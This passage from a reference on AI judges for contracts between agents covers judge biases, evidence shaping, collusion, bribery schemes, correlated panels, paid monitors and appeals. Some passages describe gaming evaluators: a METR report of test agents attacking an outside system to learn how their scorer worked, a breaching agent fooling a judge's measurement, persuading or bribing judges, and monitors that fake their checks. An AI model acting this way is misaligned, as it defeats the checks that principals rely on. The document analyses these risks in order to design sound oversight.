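| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

Awuni and colleagues found that every judge favoured its own model family, by 6.7 points on average. Accounting for human judgements of quality did not reduce the effect. Writing from a judge's own family was also more predictable to that judge, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes the preference.

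Other studies show that judges' preference for their own answers varies widely. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, whereas weaker Claude models hardly did and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. It found no preference among Llama or Mistral models for answers from their own family. *UDA* (2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers, and found differences from −38% to +90% on one dataset. A drafter therefore has to test the particular model that will judge compliance with the contract.

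CT-Bench could not test whether its judge favoured Qwen models. Wyse and colleagues used Qwen-3-235B as the judge in every game and as one of the six player models. In the main experiment, each model played against a copy of itself, so any such bias would have applied equally to both players.

The direct remedy is to use a judge from a model family that neither party belongs to. In Awuni and colleagues' data, this would have removed an advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points. It doesn't guarantee neutrality, because one party's writing may still be more familiar to the judge than the other's.

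### Names, titles and claimed support

Judges can also react to what they are told about a party. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached labels to answers and measured how much swapping them shifted the verdicts. GPT-4o most favoured answers labelled as an expert's, then those labelled as a human's, a language model's and an unknown author's, in that order. On one dataset, the shift reached 16% for GPT-4o and 22% for a Gemini model. GPT-4o also preferred answers dated 2025 to those dated 1950.

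In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran a wider set of tests on newer judges. In each test, they changed something that should not matter, such as the name of the model that wrote an answer, and counted how many verdicts changed. They then subtracted the number that changed when the same prompt was sent twice. The subtraction matters because Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts on one set of identical, repeated prompts.

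Seven of the judges were language models, five of them from 2026. Another eight were typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Attributing the worse answer to a famous model biased three of the typed decision models but none of the 2026 language models. Claiming that most people preferred the worse answer had a larger effect, changing 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for Qwen3.8-27B but 26 and 27 in 100 for two typed decision models built on it. Turning a language model into a typed decision model makes it a cheaper, faster judge, but can also make it easier to sway.

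Claimed authority sometimes counted against an answer. The median typed decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when Lukassen and colleagues added an invented citation to the worse answer, and fell to 41% when they added one to the better answer. The judges penalized answers with these citations, as the 2026 language models also did. Some of the citations were implausible, so the penalty may have been reasonable, but confirming that would require a test with real sources.

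Hiding the parties' identities is an easy way to stop labels from affecting the verdict. The judge could receive records about "Party A" and "Party B", with no names, model versions or titles. But this does not remove every preference a judge has for its own model. *UDA* describes earlier work in which large models favoured their own answers more when names were hidden, while smaller models favoured theirs more when names were shown. A contract's terms may also reveal who is who. For example, the promise to mine the iron could identify Gizmo, since only Gizmo made it.

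To check for remaining bias, a drafter can give the judge the same records twice, with the parties' names swapped the second time. The judge should reach the same verdict on the same conduct, whichever name is attached to it. The drafter should also repeat some cases without swapping the names, as Lukassen and colleagues did in their tests, to avoid mistaking random changes in the verdicts for favouritism.

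### Order, length and tone

A judge that compares two parties' accounts of a dispute has to read one first. Among the older models in Awuni and colleagues' study, the order often decided the result. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge.

Newer language models are much less sensitive to order. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, order changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the 2026 models, compared with 37 and 21 for two older ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) also reports small effects in several recent judges. But order biased all eight typed decision models, with effects of up to 24 in 100, even though every prompt included an instruction to ignore it.

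Judging each case in both orders works better than such an instruction. For a typed decision model, averaging the probabilities from the two orders removes order bias, because each account comes first once. This requires running the model twice per case, and in Lukassen and colleagues' tests it changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.8 points.

Swapping the order works less well if the judge gives only a winner. If the judge picks a different winner in each order, the result usually counts as a tie, which removes the advantage of coming first but also discards whatever the judge had correctly noticed. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping the order lowered three models' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points on deliberately misleading examples.

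Frequent ties weaken a contract's deterrence. Suppose an agent pays only if the judge finds it in breach in both orders. If swapping the order reversed 55.4% of the verdicts on breaching agents, *d* could be at most 0.446 and the transfer would have to exceed 2.24, even with no wrongful verdicts. If swapping reversed only 10%, a transfer slightly above 1.11 could be enough. Swapping the order is therefore most useful with judges whose verdicts it rarely changes, and a judge that often reverses itself should be replaced.

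The effect of length is harder to predict. *Judging the Judges* reports that three models favoured padded answers, with effects between 0.24 and 0.44, while Claude leaned towards shorter ones (−0.12) and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. *Reliability without Validity* found effects below 0.011 in all 21 judges it tested, but cautions that it used only one set of instructions and one measure of length. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, all five of the 2026 language models gave better answers lower marks when those answers were padded. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds that judges that also read images are more sensitive to length than to order, which matters for judges that receive screenshots. Depending on the judge, an agent could gain or lose by submitting a long account.

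Tone had the strongest effect on the typed decision models. Rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The 2026 language models were also vulnerable. A confident tone was not tested. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may have made the answers less clear, so tone may not explain the whole drop.

Most of the irrelevant changes mainly affected close cases. Excluding emotional tone and citations on the better answer, the changes reversed 30% of the verdicts that a typed decision model had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A party therefore gains most from such changes when the evidence is nearly balanced. Low confidence is a useful reason to re-examine a case, although tone and citations also reversed many confident verdicts.

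Having a program write both parties' records in the same format can reduce the effects of length and tone. Switching models may not help, because Lukassen and colleagues found that typed decision models and the 2026 language models changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95.

### Evidence that the parties choose or shape

A party can influence an otherwise fair judge by choosing what the judge sees. Suppose North cleaned the river on 15 of 20 days and has to submit records for ten of the 20. It can submit true records for ten days on which it cleaned. If the judge picks ten days at random instead, the sample has a 98% chance of including at least one day on which North failed. The judge should therefore choose which records to examine, from a log that includes every day.

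Persuasive reports can weaken a contract even if honest agents use them too. Suppose a judge finds a breach with probability *d* = 0.9 when an agent has breached and *f* = 0.1 when it hasn't, so that any transfer above 1.25 deters defection. If every agent's report persuades the judge to drop a third of its breach findings, correct or not, *d* falls to 0.6 and *f* to about 0.07. The judge makes fewer wrongful findings, but the transfer must now exceed 1.88, so the contract with a transfer of 1.5 no longer deters defection. The effect is larger if agents that breached are better at persuading the judge than those that complied.

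An agent can also try to win a favourable verdict without keeping its promise. If the judge measures waste only near the gauge, North can move the waste downstream and leave the river as dirty as before. This becomes easier the more an agent knows about how the judge works. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a test had attacked an outside system, apparently to learn how their scorer worked.

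Parties can also manipulate language-model judges through the material they submit, so a low error rate on ordinary records does not show how often a judge will err when a party tries to mislead it. A drafter needs a separate estimate of *d* for cases where a breaching agent tries to avoid detection.

Using evidence the parties cannot edit removes several of these opportunities. If the environment records each action as it happens, North cannot delete its failures or replace the record with its own account. A record of the page's settings would have exposed the false claim about a search filter that misled a judge in *AgentRewardBench*. *OpenComputer*'s results also support checking the facts directly. However, a record that nobody can alter may still be incomplete.

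### Collusion with the judge

Even perfect evidence does not help if the judge gains by ignoring it. Suppose Row has defected under the 1.5 contract, and the judge knows this but receives the same fee whatever it decides. If Row secretly pays the judge 0.5 for a verdict of compliance, Row saves 1 and the judge gains 0.5, while Column loses the 1.5 it was owed.

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper, published in a journal in 1986) analyses this problem with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. In one example, a factory owner cannot tell whether a worker's pieces are faulty, so a supervisor inspects a sample and reports the number of faults. If the owner can observe every payment, a fixed wage is enough to keep the supervisor honest, because the supervisor gains nothing from a false report. The owner can then base the worker's pay on the report.

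Secret payments change this, because the worker earns more if the report shows few faults and can share the extra pay with the supervisor. Both gain from the most favourable report, whatever the sample contained. In this example, the report becomes worthless to the owner, who would do better not to hire a supervisor.

Tirole notes that this is an extreme case. If the owner can later observe something related to quality, the supervisor's pay can depend on it, and the supervisor becomes useful again. For contracts between agents, the judge could post a deposit that it loses if later evidence shows a verdict was deliberately false. But discovery must be likely enough for the deposit to deter bribery. With only a one in ten chance of discovery, the deposit must exceed 15 to outweigh a bribe of 1.5.

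The hidden reward can take forms other than money. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier's studies of French public organisations, in which foremen usually sided with their workers and gave their superiors little reliable information. A language model has no obvious use for a bribe, but the company that runs it might. A judge that is also an agent could instead receive a favour when it is next a party to a contract.

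Long relationships make such exchanges easier, and Tirole suggests this is why organisations use outside consultants and move civil servants between posts. He also argues that collusion leads organisations to rely on impersonal rules instead of a supervisor's discretion. A contract could similarly change judges between games and use fixed programs for terms that need no interpretation. However, a new judge knows less about the environment, and a fixed program can't handle unforeseen cases.

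Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add the possibility that the agent pays the supervisor beforehand not to monitor. A judge bribed this way never has to give a false verdict, because it can gather too little evidence and report that the case cannot yet be judged. The contract should therefore record which evidence the judge looked at, as well as its verdict.

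### Why higher stakes can corrupt the verdict

The previous calculations treated a judge's error rates as fixed, so a larger transfer could compensate for them. That reasoning fails if a larger transfer also gives the parties more incentive to influence the judge. *Contracting in the Presence of Judicial Agency* (Bond, 2009) studies contracts enforced by a corruptible judge.

In Bond's model, the judge knows what the agent did, and both parties can secretly offer payments. The judge keeps both payments and tends to favour whoever pays more, but the party in the right has an advantage. Let *Z* be the amount that depends on the verdict. Let *b* be the total deterrent to bribery apart from the payment, including the risk of punishment and the judge's reluctance to rule wrongly. Let *e* be the corresponding deterrent when the party in the right pays to avoid an unfair verdict.

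If *b* is greater than *Z*, a bribe is not worthwhile, so nobody pays and the judge rules correctly. An agent that complied is then better off by the full *Z* than one that did not. If *b* is less than *Z*, both parties may pay, and complying leaves the agent better off by only *b* − *e* on average, no matter how large *Z* is.

The table applies this result to numbers chosen for this reference. Each judge's *b* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 4, and *e* is 0.

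| Amount that depends on the verdict | Judges open to payment | Actual incentive to comply | Average cost to the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 75% | 1.88 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 100% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 100% | 2.00 | 8.00 |

Raising the stake from 1 to 4 increases the incentive by only 1.13, and raising it further only increases the payments to the judge. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting gains 1, a stake of about 1.2 would still be enough to deter defection. If defecting gained more than 2, no contract could deter it with these judges.

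Parties who expect this may choose smaller incentives or write no contract at all. Bond points out that bribes can be rare even in a court with very corruptible judges, because people avoid relying on it. Similarly, an absence of complaints about an AI judge would be weak evidence of its integrity if agents had stopped signing contracts that depended on it.

Bond also reaches the unexpected conclusion that, under many conditions, a party in the right should not be punished for paying to avoid an unfair verdict. In the model, punishing this payment increases *e*, which makes compliance less valuable, whereas punishing the party in the wrong for bribery increases *b*, which strengthens the contract.

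Bond shows that most of the analysis also applies if the payments are lawful spending on lawyers and the side that spends more is more likely to win. Agents could compete similarly by using more computation to prepare their submissions. Limiting what each party may submit would reduce the advantage this gives, but it might also exclude evidence that an honest party needs.

Higher pay or closer supervision of judges might reduce corruption, but economic models differ on how safe these remedies are. Bond (2008), in *Persistent Court Corruption*, finds that large penalties attract dishonest officials, who can then collect larger bribes, and that high enough wages can keep a court from settling into widespread corruption. *Contracting in the shadow of a corrupt court* finds that closer monitoring of judges can reduce investment even when it greatly reduces favouritism.

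### Writing contracts for a biased court

Parties who cannot replace a biased judge can write contracts that leave it less to decide. Gennaioli (2013), in *Optimal Contracts with Enforcement Risk*, considers judges who may be biased and must interpret imperfect evidence about a complex situation. Bias makes ambiguous facts riskier, because the judge can resolve them in favour of one side. Gennaioli finds that parties insure themselves by writing simple contracts whose payments do not depend on the disputed facts and whose terms protect the party that judicial errors would hurt most.

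The up-front payment to agent 1 in the first example offers similar protection, since the judge cannot take it away. That contract still needs a transfer that depends on the verdict. If the agents used only fixed payments, the judge could no longer favour anyone, but both agents would go back to defecting. Simple terms work better for a sale, where a fixed price may be enough, than for a promise whose only purpose is to change behaviour.

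Another approach is to restrict how the judge may treat evidence. Gennaioli and Ponzetto (2015), in *Contract Innovation and Legal Evolution under Imperfect Enforcement*, assume that biased courts can refuse to verify new kinds of evidence but must accept kinds that other judges have verified before. The best contracts in their model use both new and previously verified kinds. Agents could get some of the same protection by listing in the contract the records that the judge must accept. If North and South agree beforehand that the bin counts are valid evidence, the judge cannot reject the counts just because they favour North.

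## Who should judge, and how verdicts can be checked

Simple terms and an agreed list of records leave less to decide, but someone still has to judge what remains. The choice of judge affects how much the judge knows, how much judging costs and which mistakes are likely.

| Who decides | What they know | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other party | Its own conduct and what it saw of its partner's | Almost nothing | Two honest parties accuse each other |
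| One outside judge | The contract and the records it receives | One fee | A single error, bias or bribe settles the case |
| A panel | Usually the same records for every member | One fee per member | The members make the same mistake |
| Jurors paid to match the majority | The records, plus a guess about the other jurors | Rewards and deposits | Jurors vote for what they expect to win |
| Other agents paid to monitor | Whatever they bother to check | Effort and rewards | Monitors stop checking |

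### When the other party judges

The arrangement with the least overhead has no separate judge. Each agent keeps the contract until it observes a breach by its partner, as the conditional complier does in ContractSim. In the model that Sajja and colleagues use, each party has its own observations, so two honest parties can disagree about who broke the contract first.

Suppose the caterer owes two pizzas in week 4 and sends two, but one goes missing on the way.

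1. The caterer's records show two pizzas sent, so it believes that it complied.
2. The customer receives one pizza, concludes that the caterer breached, and withholds the week 5 payment.
3. The caterer has seen no earlier breach, so it concludes that the customer broke the contract first, and it stops delivering.
4. The customer receives nothing in week 6, which seems to confirm its suspicion.

Neither party lied or misread its own evidence. By exchanging records, they would discover the missing pizza, but they might still disagree about whether the caterer had promised to send two pizzas or to get them to the customer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that organisations whose agents deal with one another define words such as "delivery" in advance. It also recommends a clause on how to resolve disputes, because each organisation may claim that its own agent acted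 correctly.

Even rare misunderstandings add up. The catering contract has six payments and five deliveries. If each of these 11 steps had a 5% chance of looking like a breach to the other party, two honest parties would complete the contract without an accusation only 57% of the time. If each party overlooked one apparent breach, they would complete it about 95% of the time, but each could also cheat once without consequences.

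This arrangement also stops working at the end of a contract. The last payment falls due after the last delivery, so the caterer has nothing left to withhold. GPT-5.6 Sol usually defected at this point.

### One AI judge and a program that pays

An outside judge can deal with the last payment if a third party holds the money. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose combining an AI judge with a smart contract, a program that holds money and releases it automatically when set conditions are met. The program can check whether a file has arrived, but not whether the market report in it is any good. The AI judge would therefore compare the finished work with the contract's requirements and return "pass" or "fail". The program would pay if the work passed, and otherwise withhold the money and alert whoever oversees the market.

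For riskier tasks, an agent would first deposit a bond. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had been malicious or negligent, the bond would go to an insurance pool or to the harmed party. The trade-off is the same as for the fines discussed above. Paying an insurance pool takes money away from the parties, while paying the harmed party gives it a reason to influence the judge.

The arrangement would be fast and fairly cheap. However, a pass-or-fail verdict has no option for "cannot yet be judged", and if the program pays immediately, there is no time to correct a mistake. A waiting period before payment would help, although it would also delay payments to honest agents. Any favouritism by the judge would affect every case it heard.

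In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge some of these risks. They want independent bodies to supply the judges, and they want the judges to be strictly tested and protected against manipulation. They also want to keep the details of monitoring and oversight secret from the agents, which would make the judge harder to game but could leave agents unsure what they were agreeing to. Random checks avoid this problem, because only the choice of cases to check has to stay secret. The paper is a proposal, and it describes many of its measures as not yet fully developed.

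### Panels that make the same mistakes

A panel can protect against one judge's errors if the judges err independently. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right in 89.6%. With five such judges, the majority is right in 94.2%.

Language models have similar training, so they often get the same cases wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better answer in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, but it would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always err together.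 On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the models averaged 71% and their majority vote scored 68%.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a larger shortfall with nine models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. The vote would have been right on about 94% if the models' errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. However, the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and a third of the items were drawn from those that people disagreed on most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

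Both papers convert the correlation into an effective number of judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.391, so they gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, the formula caps this effective number at 1/0.391, or about 2.6, however large the panel. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number describes the loss of information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

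The next table, calculated for this reference, shows how correlation between the judges' votes affects a contract. Each judge has *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1. In the correlated rows, the three judges vote as one judge in 56% of cases and independently in the rest, which gives a correlation of 0.56. The last column is for the Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting gains 1.

| Panel | *d* | *f* | Minimum transfer |
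|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.43 |
| Three independent judges, majority | 0.90 | 0.03 | 1.15 |
| Three correlated judges, majority | 0.84 | 0.07 | 1.29 |
| Three independent judges, unanimous | 0.51 | 0.001 | 1.96 |
| Three correlated judges, unanimous | 0.67 | 0.06 | 1.62 |

A majority vote helps only about half as much when the judges are correlated as when they are independent. Requiring a unanimous finding of breach protects compliant agents well if the judges are independent, with a wrongful verdict in one case per thousand, but the rate rises to 56 per thousand if they are correlated.

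Shared evidence limits a panel even if its members think differently. Suppose the log leaves out the decisive fact in 10% of cases, so every judge gets those wrong, and the judges err independently in the others. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time overall would reach a correct majority in 87% of cases, and no panel of such judges, whatever its size, could exceed 90%.

Choosing models from different companies does little to reduce the correlation. Hossain and colleagues measured an average of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and smaller open-weight ones was only 0.07, but the smaller models were right 66% of the time. A mixed panel of 11 scored 91.5%, less than the three leading models on their own.

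More sophisticated ways of counting votes don't solve the problem either. Kohli found that established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the right answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of cases with trusted answers and using the results to choose a voting rule. On eight further datasets, their method selected an ordinary majority vote every time. A drafter with money for nine models would probably do better to spend most of it finding the most accurate judge and improving the records.

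### Jurors paid to match the majority

Panel members also need a reason to study the evidence. Kleros, an arbitration service that runs on a blockchain, rewards jurors for voting with the majority. The general scheme, known as SchellingCoin, works like this:

1. Each juror puts down a deposit and receives the evidence.
2. The jurors vote without seeing one another's votes.
3. Jurors in the majority receive a reward, while the others receive nothing or lose some of their deposit.

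Jurors can be paid for matching each other's votes, so nobody has to know the right answer to pay them. A juror who expects the others to vote honestly is most likely to match them by voting honestly too.

However, the scheme rewards a juror for predicting the verdict, which can differ from the juror's honest opinion. Suppose a juror notices an unusual exception that excuses Row, but thinks there is a 70% chance that the majority will miss it. If jurors in the majority get 1 and the others get nothing, the juror can expect 0.7 on average from voting for breach and 0.3 from voting honestly. Row could lose even if every juror noticed the exception, as long as each expected the others to overlook it.

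The scheme is also vulnerable to a bribery attack that Buterin (2015) credits to Andrew Miller in *The P + epsilon Attack*. Suppose Row has breached the contract, and the reward for voting with the majority is 1. Row promises to pay 1.1 to every juror who votes for compliance, but only if the majority finds a breach. The table shows what one juror receives.

| Juror's vote | Majority finds breach | Majority finds compliance |
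|---|---|---|
| Breach | 1 | 0 |
| Compliance, without the bribe | 0 | 1 |
| Compliance, with the bribe | 1.1 | 1 |

With the bribe, a juror earns more by voting for compliance, however the majority votes. If all the jurors reason this way, the majority finds compliance, the condition for the bribe is not met, and Row pays nothing. Row only has to convince the jurors that it would pay, for example by locking the money in a smart contract. A successful bribe to a single judge, by contrast, normally costs money.

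The table treats the majority as fixed, but a juror's own vote can sometimes decide it. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *The P + epsilon Attack* pointed out that a juror who knows the others are split 49 to 49 gains nothing by taking the bribe, because it earns 1 whichever way it votes. The commenter accepted that a juror would rarely know the vote was so close.

A forum post, *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, argues that even the basic scheme may be somewhat resistant to such attacks. Column could make the opposite promise, paying 1.1 for a vote for breach if the majority finds compliance. Each juror would then earn most by being in the minority, and at least one promise would probably cost money. The post also mentions paying jurors in a token that should lose value if people learn that the verdicts are corrupt. This gives jurors a shared interest in honest verdicts, but one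 juror in a large group may still gain more from a bribe than from protecting the token.

Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by George and Lesaege on supplying smart contracts with outside facts. The paper covers numerical values, such as prices, which are easier to compare than interpretations of an ambiguous promise.

### Paying other agents to monitor

Jurors usually hear disputes that others bring to them. In an open system, where agents come and go, other agents can also look for violations. Fines work badly in such systems because an agent that owes one can leave and return under another name.

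*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes a system that pays monitors in tokens, which agents need in order to use the system. In the paper's example, agents pay one token to post content online. A volunteer checks each post before it appears and earns tokens only for finding a violation. If 5% of posts violate the rules by accident, each finding earns 20 tokens, so a check earns one token on average. The monitor can prove the violation quickly, so nobody has to judge a dispute.

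This method cannot stop every deliberate violation. If monitors caught every one, no agent would attempt any, and monitors would earn nothing. They would then only pretend to check, to save effort, and violations would become profitable again. The 2016 design therefore leaves some posts unchecked, chosen after the agent has submitted. If a violating post is worth twice as much to its author as a proper one, checking half of all posts makes the two equally profitable on average. A small number of violations continues, which gives monitors a reason to keep checking. The designer can make that number as small as desired.

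Many violations are matters of judgement and can't be proved quickly. *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to communities such as Wikipedia, where people may disagree about borderline cases. A single monitor could falsely report an article because it disliked the point of view, so a randomly chosen committee votes instead. The table shows a monitor's approximate payment in tokens if 5% of submissions are bad. The submitter pays the monitors' gains and receives their losses.

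| Monitor's vote | Committee agrees | Committee disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0 | −1 |
| Unacceptable | +19 | −1 |

A lazy monitor that always votes "acceptable" loses an average of 0.05 tokens per case, and one that always votes "unacceptable" loses a tiny amount. A monitor that checks honestly and is wrong 10% of the time gains about 0.75. The large payment for correctly finding a violation makes up for how rarely violations occur.

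To save effort, the committee can work in two stages. Five monitors vote first, and their verdict stands if at least four agree. Otherwise, five more join, and the submission needs more than five favourable votes out of ten. If each monitor errs 10% of the time, the first five settle over 90% of cases. The 2017 paper puts the rates of wrongful rejection and wrongful acceptance both below 0.05%, but this seems too optimistic. A tie counts as a rejection, so by this reference's calculation the committee rejects about 0.17% of good submissions and accepts about 0.06% of bad ones. Both figures also assume that monitors err independently. If they effectively cast a single shared vote in a fifth of cases, each error rate would be at least 2%.

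The payments have the same weakness as those for jurors because they also depend on agreement. If every monitor always votes "acceptable", no monitor gains by voting differently. Alechina and colleagues expect honest monitoring to prevail because most community members want the rules enforced, but agents that care only about tokens might not want that.

Random selection partly protects against collusion. If ten of 500 volunteers conspire, the chance that at least two of them are chosen for a ten-member committee is about 1.5%. But one operator could enter hundreds of agents under different names. Tomašev and colleagues would make this harder by tying every agent's identity to a verified legal owner.

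Paid monitoring also needs a large community whose members keep using the system. Two agents alone have no bystanders to monitor them, and the 2016 simulations used 1,000 agents. Even in a large community, a ten-member committee is worthwhile only if each check costs less than a tenth of what a submission is worth.

### When an appeal helps

Extra judges are most useful in cases the first judge got wrong, and the parties often know which cases those are. An appeal fee can make use of this knowledge, like the complaint fee described earlier.

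Suppose the contract has a transfer of 1.5, and the judge has *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1. The losing party may appeal once to a second, equally accurate judge, for a fee of 0.5 that it gets back if it wins. If the two judges' errors are independent, Row's expected gain from appealing a breach verdict depends on what it did:

- If Row complied, it has a 90% chance of winning, so it expects to gain 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.30, and it appeals.
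- If Row breached, it has a 20% chance of winning, so it expects to gain 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.10, and it accepts the verdict.

Column can also appeal if the judge clears Row. By appealing, Column expects to gain 1.10 if it saw Row breach and to lose 0.30 if Row complied. Both parties therefore appeal only wrong verdicts. If only Row could appeal, the procedure would correct wrongful breach verdicts but not missed breaches.

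The second judge adds less the more often it repeats the first one's errors. The last column shows how much Row gains by cooperating, not counting any lost fees.

| Second judge | Final *d* | Final *f* | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors independent of the first judge's | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Always makes the same errors | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

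The right kind of second judge depends on why the first one erred. Running the same model again on the same record can correct a random slip, but not a consistent misreading of the contract. A different model might read the contract correctly, although the correlations above show that it often won't. If the record lacks the decisive fact, the appeal needs new evidence or a program that inspects the environment. The second judge should reach its verdict before seeing the first one, because some judges follow what they believe others have decided.

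New evidence on appeal should be limited, because a party that could submit anything might hold back its best material, see how the first hearing went, and then try again. The contract could allow new evidence only if the party could not have produced it earlier, or if it comes from a log that neither party can edit. The program holding the money should also wait until the time for appeals has passed before releasing it.

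The fee separates good appeals from bad ones only if the parties know what happened. The caterer and the customer with the missing pizza both believe they are right, so either would pay to appeal. Settling their dispute requires delivery records or a definition of "delivery", and a third opinion on the same two sets of records would add little.

### Designs for disputes between AI agents

Several recent designs include an appeals stage. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) describes a protocol for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. If their vote on an item is unclear or someone contests it, an arbiter or a panel reviews the discussion and the vote, then makes a binding decision. The arbiters are also agents, so they may share the voters' errors. The protocol has them judge how participants behaved, not whether the disputed content is true.

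*Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2025) focuses on checking the evidence. When a task goes wrong or agents' messages conflict, the system retrieves the original records and compares them with a cryptographic fingerprint made earlier. Somebody then judges the case, and a blockchain program carries out the penalty. Agents that can't provide valid records lose access to later tasks, which discourages them from deleting unfavourable evidence. The fingerprint reveals later changes to a record, but not errors or gaps in the original.

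*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) has people make the final decision. In its example scenario, a compliance agent blocks a €340,000 payment because of an allegedly outdated news report. Three people then have 72 hours to review the agent's recorded reasoning and decide. One of them works for the company that handled the payment, so the panel is not fully independent. The recorded reasoning may also not show what caused the agent's decision. The scenario illustrates the procedure but does not test it.

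*A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) sets rules for disputes over software components that agents use. A contested release stays on hold until a named authority has confirmed it against several kinds of evidence. If the authority can't be reached, the system does less instead of proceeding without approval. The researchers ran a small reference model on invented cases but have not completed an experiment at a realistic scale.

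*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), a study of a social network for AI agents, reproduces a February 2026 post in which an agent announced a "complete legal system" for agents. Payments would be held in escrow, and neutral arbitrators who had put up deposits could divide the money between the parties. The post is the agent's own claim about its software and contains no evidence of how well the arbitrators decide. The judge that Wyse and colleagues built for CT-Bench did rule on moves in actual games, but the players could not appeal.
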